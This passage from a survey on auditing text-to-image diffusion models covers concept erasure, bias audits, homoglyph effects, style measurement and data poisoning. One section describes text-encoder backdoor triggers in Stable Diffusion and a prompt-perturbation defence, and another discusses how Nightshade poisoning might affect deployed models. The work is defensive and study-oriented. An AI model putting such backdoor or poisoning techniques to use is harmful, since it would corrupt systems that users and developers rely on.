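To explain a single picture, they removed tokens from the mixture one at a time, redrawing the picture from the same noise each time. If CLIP's image encoder rated the two pictures as almost identical, they left the token out. In one case, only "twisted" and "gecko" remained from the mixture for a snake. The method also linked sweet peppers to fingers, apparently because they have similar shapes. A map of word meanings would be unlikely to predict that connection.

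The removal step intervenes on the mixture rather than on the original word. It shows that Stable Diffusion can draw a convincing snake from "twisted" and "gecko". It doesn't prove that the model uses anything related to geckos when a user types "snake", because several mixtures might reproduce the same pictures. Removing "gecko" from the model and then prompting it with "snake" would test this.

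### Erasing one concept and measuring the others

*Concept erasure*, the unlearning of a chosen concept, makes that kind of test possible. Many methods retrain the denoiser to minimise

‖ε_θ′(e) − ε_θ(t)‖² + ‖ε_θ′(n) − ε_θ(n)‖²

where ε_θ is the original model's noise estimate for a prompt, ε_θ′ is the edited model's, and e is the concept to erase. The first term makes the edited model treat e as the original treated t, the destination concept, which is often an empty prompt. The second keeps the response to a neutral prompt n unchanged.

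Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used erasure to map how concepts depend on one another. They chose 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment) and erased them one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and measured how far each concept's recognition rate had fallen. The recognition rate was the share of pictures for which the correct label was among an image classifier's top five labels.

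The harm was mostly local. Erasing "English springer" damaged the other four dog breeds but left most other concepts about as recognisable as before. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh" or "gun" also had little effect on most of the 25 concepts. The bleed-through from poisoning was likewise strongest near the target. Since the two methods change the model in very different ways, this common pattern is good evidence that related concepts rely on some of the same parts of the model.

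The comparison is limited because the two studies defined closeness differently. The poisoning study used distances between text embeddings, while Bui and colleagues used the classifier's guesses about the generator's pictures. For instance, they counted "Clumber spaniel" as a close relative of "English springer" because it was among the top ten guesses for 315 of the 500 pictures of English springers. Their results therefore show that erasure harms visually similar concepts, but not how well text distance would have predicted the harm.

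Another finding was that erasing concept A could damage concept B more than erasing B damaged A. A map made only of distances can't represent this asymmetry, because a distance is the same in both directions.

"Oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church's bells) also got worse whichever concept the team erased. Both were weak before any erasure, with recognition rates of roughly 60% when most others were near 100%. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the weak and fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". Predicting which concepts an edit will damage apparently requires knowing how well the model draws each one, as well as what is near it. Differences in fragility might also explain some of the asymmetry.

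The top-five rule may hide some damage, since a vague picture of a spaniel could count as any of several breeds. Under the stricter top-one rule, recognition of "oboe" fell by more than 30 percentage points whichever concept the team erased. Bui and colleagues also say that more sensitive measures can detect weak effects on distant concepts, so "local" describes only the strong effects.

### A nearby destination does less harm

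Bui and colleagues then kept the erased concept the same and varied the destination. When the destination was a synonym, other concepts hardly changed, but the model often kept drawing the erased concept. Unrelated destinations did about as much harm as an empty prompt. Close relatives that weren't synonyms, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", worked best. A broad category such as "dog" was less reliable and still damaged other breeds.

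The team based Adaptive Guided Erasure on this result. For each concept, the method uses distances between text embeddings to shortlist 100 candidate destinations, then uses the generator's response to find those that the edit affects strongly. When the team erased five of ten ImageNet classes, the other five stayed recognisable in 95.6% of pictures, compared with 97.6% in the unedited model and 56.1% with ESD.

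The choice of candidate words also affected how well erasure worked. With a list from ChatGPT, the search often returned near-synonyms, such as "chapel" for "church". The erased concepts were then missing from the classifier's top five guesses in only 42% of pictures, compared with 93% when the candidates were ImageNet classes.

In a larger test, the team erased all 25 concepts at once and measured recognition of 75 others, 25 similar to the erased ones and 50 unrelated. With ESD, average recognition fell from 98% to 61% for the similar concepts and from 96% to 78% for the unrelated ones (averages calculated from the published group scores). The unrelated concepts lost less on average, but there were twice as many of them, so the total loss was about the same in both groups. In a full vocabulary, where nearly all concepts are unrelated to the erased ones, most of the loss would probably affect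 those unrelated concepts.

Some similar concepts survived erasure surprisingly well. After the team erased five dog breeds with ESD, pictures of five other animals, including a Chihuahua, a wolf and a hyena, were still recognisable 94% of the time. When it erased musical instruments, the figure for other instruments was only 33%. Concepts that people would judge equally similar can be very different inside the model.

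### Removing knowledge or avoiding it

A model that no longer draws a dog when prompted may have lost its knowledge of dogs, or it may only have stopped connecting the prompt to that knowledge. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call these *destruction-based removal* and *guidance-based avoidance* in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, every method looked successful, and a classifier recognised the erased concept in fewer than 5% of pictures. But erased concepts can sometimes be recovered, so a failed prompt doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

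The methods that seemed to remove knowledge more thoroughly also did more damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised those concepts in 52% to 60% of pictures after the three most thorough edits, and in 70% to 75% after the other four. This would be expected if concepts share parts of the model, because destroying the parts that draw one concept also removes parts that others need. An edit that only redirects the prompt can leave those parts intact. SAeUron belongs with this second kind of edit because it blocks features during generation without changing the generator's weights.

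Lu and colleagues also mapped how pictures of an erased concept change as the edit gets stronger. They strengthened the edit in stages, generated 25 pictures of the concept at each stage, and tracked their average position in CLIP's image embedding space. With two methods that seem to destroy knowledge, the average moved steadily away from its starting point, and the model often settled on one substitute concept. With two versions of ESD, the average moved less as the edit grew stronger, and the pictures became more varied, like those the model draws without a prompt. Some methods looked like removal in one test and avoidance in another, so the distinction isn't absolute.

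UCE damaged unrelated concepts the least of the methods in this study. They were recognisable in 75% of pictures, compared with about 78% for the unedited model. But in experiments by Bui and colleagues, recognition of the other concepts, by the same top-one measure, was 23% after UCE erased five concepts and 0% after it erased 25. The most likely reason for the difference is that Lu and colleagues erased concepts one at a time, although the studies may also have used different settings.

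This result may help explain why a model collapses when attackers poison hundreds of concepts. UCE uses no training pictures, so contradictions between pictures and captions can't have caused this failure. Excessive drift in the weights explains the failure better, though poisoning could still cause collapse through a different mechanism.

### Checking the neighbours of a suspicious word

Researchers can also compare a word's position on the map before and after someone else changes the model. In a *backdoor* attack, a hidden trigger in the prompt makes the generator produce a picture the attacker chose. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, examined two attacks that alter the text side of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one, the trigger "beautiful car" produced a picture of a chow chow dog.

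The team plotted the text embedding space with t-SNE. Before the attack, "beautiful car" was close to variants such as "beautiful automobile". Afterwards, it had moved away from them and aligned with "chow chow". The variants kept their normal meaning, which suggests that slightly changing the prompt could work as a defence. When the team misspelled the trigger as "beautful car", the model drew a car. Small automatic changes to prompts cut the success rate from 100% to 0% for all four triggers used in the two attacks.

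An attack doesn't always show up as a loss of neighbours. The other attack used an unusual character that looks like an ordinary letter. This character had no very close neighbours to begin with, so the only visible change was its move towards the attacker's target, "a lightning strike".

The plots are a demonstration rather than a working detector, because Chew and colleagues already knew the triggers. An auditor would need a clean copy of the same encoder and would have to compare each token's full embedding, rather than its t-SNE position, between the two versions. The comparison should use the encoder's output, since positions in the token table can be misleading. Checking about 50,000 tokens is a small job, but a trigger could also be a phrase, and there are far too many phrases to check. Ordinary fine-tuning also moves words, so the auditor would need to know how much movement is normal.

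Chew and colleagues also tested VillanDiffusion, an attack that changes the denoiser but leaves the text encoder unchanged. Altering the prompts made the attack less effective, but it still worked 28% to 30% of the time. A map of the text encoder would look the same before and after this attack, so an auditor would have to examine the denoiser or the pictures it produces.

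## Auditing generated images and deployed systems

An auditor who can't see a generator's weights has to work from its images, using an outside feature extractor to turn thousands of them into embeddings, labels or captions. The extractor groups concepts in its own way, so an apparent fault in the generator may come from the extractor instead.

### Finding sentences that a text encoder confuses

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system that uses the text encoder to narrow the search for mistakes, since trying prompts at random is slow. If two sentences differ in meaning but have nearly the same embedding, a generator that relies on that embedding will probably draw at least one of them wrongly.

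1. The program compares every pair of sentences in a collection of captions. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest cosine similarity in CLIP's text space, provided that a separate language model, DistilRoBERTa, gives them a similarity below 0.7.
2. A language model such as GPT-4 reads the pairs and describes the kinds of error behind them, such as ignoring "not" or treating "a few" and "many" alike.
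3. A language model writes new pairs for each kind of error. A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

None of these steps generates a picture, so the search takes little compute. GPT-4 identified 14 kinds of error, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 eight. The team tested each kind on 82 new pairs. Twelve of the 14 succeeded at least half the time, and seven at least three-quarters of the time. Without the collected pairs, the language models named only two of the 14, and the average success rate was 29.3%. Most of the discoveries therefore came from the embeddings rather than from what the language models had already learned about CLIP.

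A "success" means that two prompts have similar embeddings, which doesn't guarantee a wrong picture. The team therefore generated pictures for 100 MultiMon pairs and for 100 control pairs, which came from the same process but started with random captions. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL or Midjourney 5.1 for each pair. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong in 80% of the MultiMon pairs and 20% of the control pairs. Each pair had two pictures, so as few as 40% of the MultiMon pictures could have been wrong.

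Failures became more common as CLIP similarity rose, and about 65% of pairs failed at a similarity of around 0.88. Distances in an open text encoder thus predicted errors in the generated images. The test included a closed system, Midjourney, but the pooled results don't show how well the method worked on it alone. Human labellers also guarded against the extractors' errors by marking pairs that described the same scene, such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house", which DistilRoBERTa might have wrongly treated as different.

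The errors may carry over to generators with other encoders. Tong and colleagues tried 27 prompts on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is secret, and both failed about 70% of the time. But the team had already picked those prompts as good examples for the figures in an early version of the paper, and there was no control group. When the team repeated the full search with T5, they found eight kinds of error, with an average success rate of 77.3%. They describe confusion about time as unique to T5, although it also appears in their list for CLIP. An auditor of FLUX.2 would need to repeat the search with its Mistral text encoder.

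When nobody outside the company knows the encoder, an auditor can compare the pictures instead. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) compares pictures of 150 abstract concepts in Chinese, including 30 pairs of near-synonyms, from six generators, among them GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash. In one test, a vision-language model chooses which of two near-synonyms a picture shows. Another test checks whether the picture's embedding is closer to the average for its own word or for the other word. For "oath" and "promise", the two tests were right 47% and 53% of the time on average, about as good as guessing.

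Two kinds of test make it less likely that one extractor's blind spot explains the result. But a low score doesn't prove that the generator confuses the words, because a person might not be able to draw an oath and a promise differently either. *ACVA-Bench* scored three pictures per concept from each generator. If the near-synonym tests used the same pictures, the result for one pair and one generator depends on only six pictures.

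### Comparing portraits with labour statistics

Other audits look for associations that the prompt doesn't specify, such as a profession that is nearly always shown as male. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2, which were leading systems in early 2023. They measured which reference portraits each generated face resembled rather than assigning it a gender or ethnicity, because a generated person has neither.

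The team generated 2,040 reference portraits from 68 prompts that combined different words for gender and ethnicity. They embedded the portraits with BLIP, using its internal response to a question about the person's appearance, so that the embedding would depend more on the person than on the background. They grouped the embeddings into 24 clusters, then generated portraits for 146 professions and counted how many fell into each cluster.

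One cluster, made up mainly of portraits generated from prompts for white men, received 40.1% of the profession pictures. The table sorts the professions into five equal groups by the share of women in each profession's US workforce. For each system, it gives the share of pictures in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
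|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

All three systems followed the workforce's ranking but exaggerated the imbalance in mixed professions. In the middle group, where almost half of real workers are women, only 6% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into these clusters. The comparison with real workers is approximate because the clusters don't correspond exactly to gender, and some of these also contained many portraits from prompts for non-binary people.

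As a check, the team had two programs describe the pictures in words and counted the gendered terms. The table's rows average 39%, 34% and 18% for the three systems, compared with 38%, 33% and 20% from the captions and 38%, 31% and 22% from BLIP's short answers. This close agreement makes it unlikely that the clustering created the pattern. But the three measures aren't fully independent, because BLIP supplied both the clusters and the short answers, and both BLIP and the captioning program were trained on the same photograph collection, MS-COCO.

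DALL·E 2 posed a further problem because its maker could have rewritten prompts, filtered pictures or changed the model between tests without telling users. An audit of a closed service measures the combined effect of everything between the user's prompt and the picture, so it can't identify which part caused a bias. That matters less to someone who only wants to know what the service produces.

### Counting what appears in the pictures

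*Stable Bias* tested for associations that the team had chosen in advance. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, built a tool called Concept2Concept to find associations that nobody thought to look for. A detector called Florence-2 labels and locates the objects in each picture, and the program then calculates

P(c) = (pictures containing c) ÷ (all pictures)

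for every label c. It does the same for pairs of labels that appear together. It also measures how much P(c) varies between prompts, relative to its average. A label with low variation appears whatever the prompt, while a label with high variation depends on particular words.

A fast version of SDXL drew a woman in about 60% of its pictures of people "jogging" and a man in about 80% of its pictures of people "running". The words are near-synonyms, so a map of word meanings would probably place them close together and not show this difference. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a wheelchair in nearly every picture of "a person with a disability". The team also generated ten pictures from that prompt with ChatGPT's 4o model, which shows that the tool works on closed systems, but ten pictures are too few to estimate a rate.

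The tool can also find labels that an image generator interprets differently than intended. In a synthetic copy of the ImageNet dataset, the label "turnstile" produced images of the band Turnstile, and "redbone", a breed of dog, produced images of people. The team also checked Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of prompts and the images users preferred, and found child sexual abuse material. The maintainers took the dataset offline after receiving the report.

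Abdel Magid and colleagues also repeated the *Stable Bias* profession test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found women in 28.4% of the pictures, compared with 31.1% in the original test of Stable Diffusion 2. This shows that others can reproduce the result, but it is weak evidence that the measurement is right, because both teams used BLIP to identify gender. When they tried to reproduce a different audit, Try Before You Bias, they got 19.6% instead of 31.6%. They had left out many of that audit's prompts, and they noticed that many pictures contained no detectable person.

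### How the auditor's model affects the result

A simple example shows how a detector's errors can look like bias in a generator. Suppose a detector correctly labels 95% of men but only 80% of women, and labels the others as the opposite gender. If half the people in the pictures are women, the detector reports

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

and a balanced generator seems to favour men. If 20% are women, the errors happen to cancel and the detector reports 20%. A true difference of 30 percentage points between two generators therefore shrinks to 22.5. The ranking of the generators is still correct, but only if the detector makes errors at the same rates on both.

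Abdel Magid and colleagues compared five detectors on the jogging and running pictures and found clear differences in which concepts they detected and how often. Florence-2 detected the most distinct concepts, which was one reason they chose it. But a detector can also score higher on this count by reporting concepts that aren't in the pictures. Testing the detectors on pictures with labels checked by people would show which was most accurate. Two of the others relied on captions from BLIP, so agreement between those two would be weaker evidence that they were right.

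### Audits of later generators

Several audits from 2026 cover newer models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin tone in the closed systems Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) audits Stable Diffusion from version 1.5 to version 3 Medium, along with GPT-image-1. In pictures of various occupations, the share of people who looked white rose slightly from the oldest Stable Diffusion version to the newest. The share was 68.8% for judges.

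The same audit reports that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is less biased on average but more sensitive to a prompt's wording. To measure sensitivity, the audit tried five wordings per occupation, generated 20 pictures for each wording and calculated the standard deviation of the percentage of men across wordings. The standard deviation averaged 9.6 for version 1.5 and 13.3 for version 3 Medium.

Chance could produce much of this sensitivity. If the true share of men is p whatever the wording, samples of 20 pictures will still vary, with a standard deviation of

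√(p(1 − p) / 20)

The level expected from chance is about 6.7 percentage points when 90% of the people are men and 11.2 when half are. A generator that becomes more balanced will therefore appear more sensitive even if wording has no effect. The measured 13.3 is above the chance level, so some of the effect may be real, but the rise between versions is weak evidence of greater sensitivity. The same arithmetic might explain why occupations with mostly women seemed more sensitive than those with mostly men, if the generators drew the men's occupations as almost entirely male.

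Other audits have produced conflicting results on gender. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found a fairly even gender balance in all except Stable Diffusion 1.5, but much less racial diversity. *BAFIS* (2026) found a strong bias towards men in Midjourney 6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground 2.5. *BiasIG* had found Playground 2.5 fairly balanced, so the two audits must have differed in their prompts, their scoring or what they meant by "balanced".

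The language of the prompt also affects bias. In *BAFIS*, German prompts generally produced less gender bias than English ones but more ethnic bias. The largest ethnic group's share of Midjourney's pictures rose from 70% with English prompts to 81% with German ones. German job titles usually have separate masculine and feminine forms, so an auditor who uses only one form influences the result.

### A letter that changes the culture shown

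Changing a prompt in a way the user can't see may change the picture. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) replaced Latin letters in prompts with near-identical letters from other scripts. Replacing the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek capital alpha made DALL·E 2 draw cities with traditional Greek architecture. Other letters changed people's facial features and clothing in ways that reflected cultural stereotypes.

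To measure the effect, the team generated pictures with and without the foreign letter. They then compared both with a description that named the expected culture, such as "a small Greek town":

relative bias = average of (S(with letter) − S(without letter)) ÷ S(without letter)

Here S is the cosine similarity between a picture and the description. If S rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, all five tested letters had noticeable effects, and the Greek letter mainly affected buildings.

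Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, so the team calculated S with a different model, OpenCLIP ViT-H. This reduced the risk that the generator and the measuring model would share associations. The safeguard doesn't work for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which the team also tested, because that model uses OpenCLIP ViT-H as its text encoder.

The text encoder seems to be the source of the effect. In CLIP's text space, words for a culture were closer than other words to letters from its script, and this association was statistically significant for all five scripts the team tested. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association. The team also subtracted a Latin letter's embedding from a foreign letter's and added the difference to the embedding of a prompt written only in Latin letters. The image changed in a similar way.

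Retraining the encoder provided even stronger evidence. Struppek and colleagues trained CLIP for 500 steps to treat the five letters as ordinary ones and left the rest of the generator unchanged. This removed almost all of the effect and hardly changed FID, a measure of picture quality (17.05 before, 17.22 after).

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) makes a similar claim about gender bias with less direct evidence. It found the same pattern in versions of Stable Diffusion with different text encoders and concluded that the bias begins in the text embedding. However, encoders trained on web captions might share a bias, and so might denoisers trained on web pictures. Changing only the encoder, as the study of look-alike letters did, separates these explanations better.

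### Measuring how well a model imitates an artist

Concept2Concept relies on detecting objects and so can't measure style. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained a feature extractor to measure it. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on about 512,000 pictures with tags for artists, media and movements. This training made the embeddings similar for pictures that shared a tag. It also made them insensitive to flips and rotations, but not to blurring or changes in colour, which would alter the style.

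To audit a generator, the team averaged the embeddings of an artist's paintings and scored the similarity of the result to pictures generated from the prompt "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name. After looking at the output for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present. To check that the score wasn't just measuring an artist's usual subjects, they also prompted for a fixed subject, such as a woman reading. The scores with and without a fixed subject were strongly correlated.

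Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low at this. Somepalli and colleagues later learned of a report that the developers had left his work out of the newer model's training data. They had detected the loss from the score, without access to that data. But they couldn't tell from the score whether the omission caused the loss, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which may have learned less about his name.

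The extractor has trouble telling similar artists apart. When given a painting and asked to find others by the same artist, its top result was correct 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and about 0.1% for guessing among 1,119 artists. It often confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Picasso with Georges Braque. A high score for Monet might therefore mean only that the picture looks impressionist, so an auditor should compare it with the scores for similar artists such as Sisley. Thirty untrained people did worse than most of the extractors on a similar task, so asking ordinary viewers isn't an easy solution.

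The new extractor's advantage was smaller on generated pictures. With simple prompts, its top match was correct 24.5% of the time, compared with 22.3% for CLIP, but with prompts written by real users it did slightly worse than CLIP (5.7% against 6.1%). Some of these errors may come from the generator, since no extractor can identify a style that the generator failed to reproduce. The extractor was also trained on a subset of LAION, the family of web datasets used to train Stable Diffusion, so the two may share mistaken links between artists and pictures.

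A second extractor would help with this. *DiffSim* (2024) proposes a similarity measure that uses a diffusion model's features without further training. But if that model is closely related to the generator under audit, its features may have the same blind spots as the generator.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The same methods could help show whether Glaze or Nightshade has affected a deployed model. The makers still maintain Glaze, and their website offers a Windows version that supports Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards, along with a Japanese translation. The home page gives no download figures, but these would indicate interest in the tools rather than their effect, because people who download them may never publish an altered picture.

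An altered picture can harm a general model only if a developer collects it and keeps it after filtering, and enough of the perturbation survives any resizing or compression. The training set also needs enough such pictures of the same concept. About 100 corrupted a concept in a small update, but that number would be heavily diluted in a large dataset. If a developer collected a million Nightshade pictures spread evenly over 10,000 concepts, each concept would have 100 poisoned pictures. In a dataset like LAION-Aesthetic, that is only about one for every 10,000 related clean pictures.

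Real artists wouldn't spread their pictures so evenly. Popular subjects such as fantasy art could receive far more poisoned pictures, especially if a developer updated a model on recent pictures from art websites. But if artists poisoned their dragon pictures toward different destination concepts, the effects would partly cancel out. The total number of poisoned pictures is therefore a poor guide to their effect unless we also know which concepts they show and how the developer uses them.

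Glaze requires a different test because it could protect an artist from a mimic without damaging any public model. Auditors would miss this protection if they tested a commercial generator, but they could measure it with a style-similarity score on the mimic's own model.

An auditor without access to the model could look for poisoning by sending the same prompts to successive versions of a service. A drop in quality wouldn't be enough to show poisoning, because leaving an artist out of the training data can also make a style disappear, as the Rutkowski case shows. Nightshade should leave a more specific pattern, in which the same wrong concept appears each time and related concepts are also affected. This would still be only suggestive, since the company might have changed the text encoder, the filters or its hidden rewriting of prompts at the same time.

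A lack of visible damage is just as hard to interpret, because the finished model would look the same whether the developer never collected any poisoned pictures, filtered them out, or trained on too few to affect it.

The developer could get a much clearer answer by running a detector such as LightShed on the training data and then training two otherwise identical models, one with the flagged pictures and one without. If only the model trained on the flagged pictures confused the poisoned concepts, those pictures would be the likely cause. Replacing them with clean pictures of the same subjects in the second model's training data would also rule out the number of examples as the reason for the difference.
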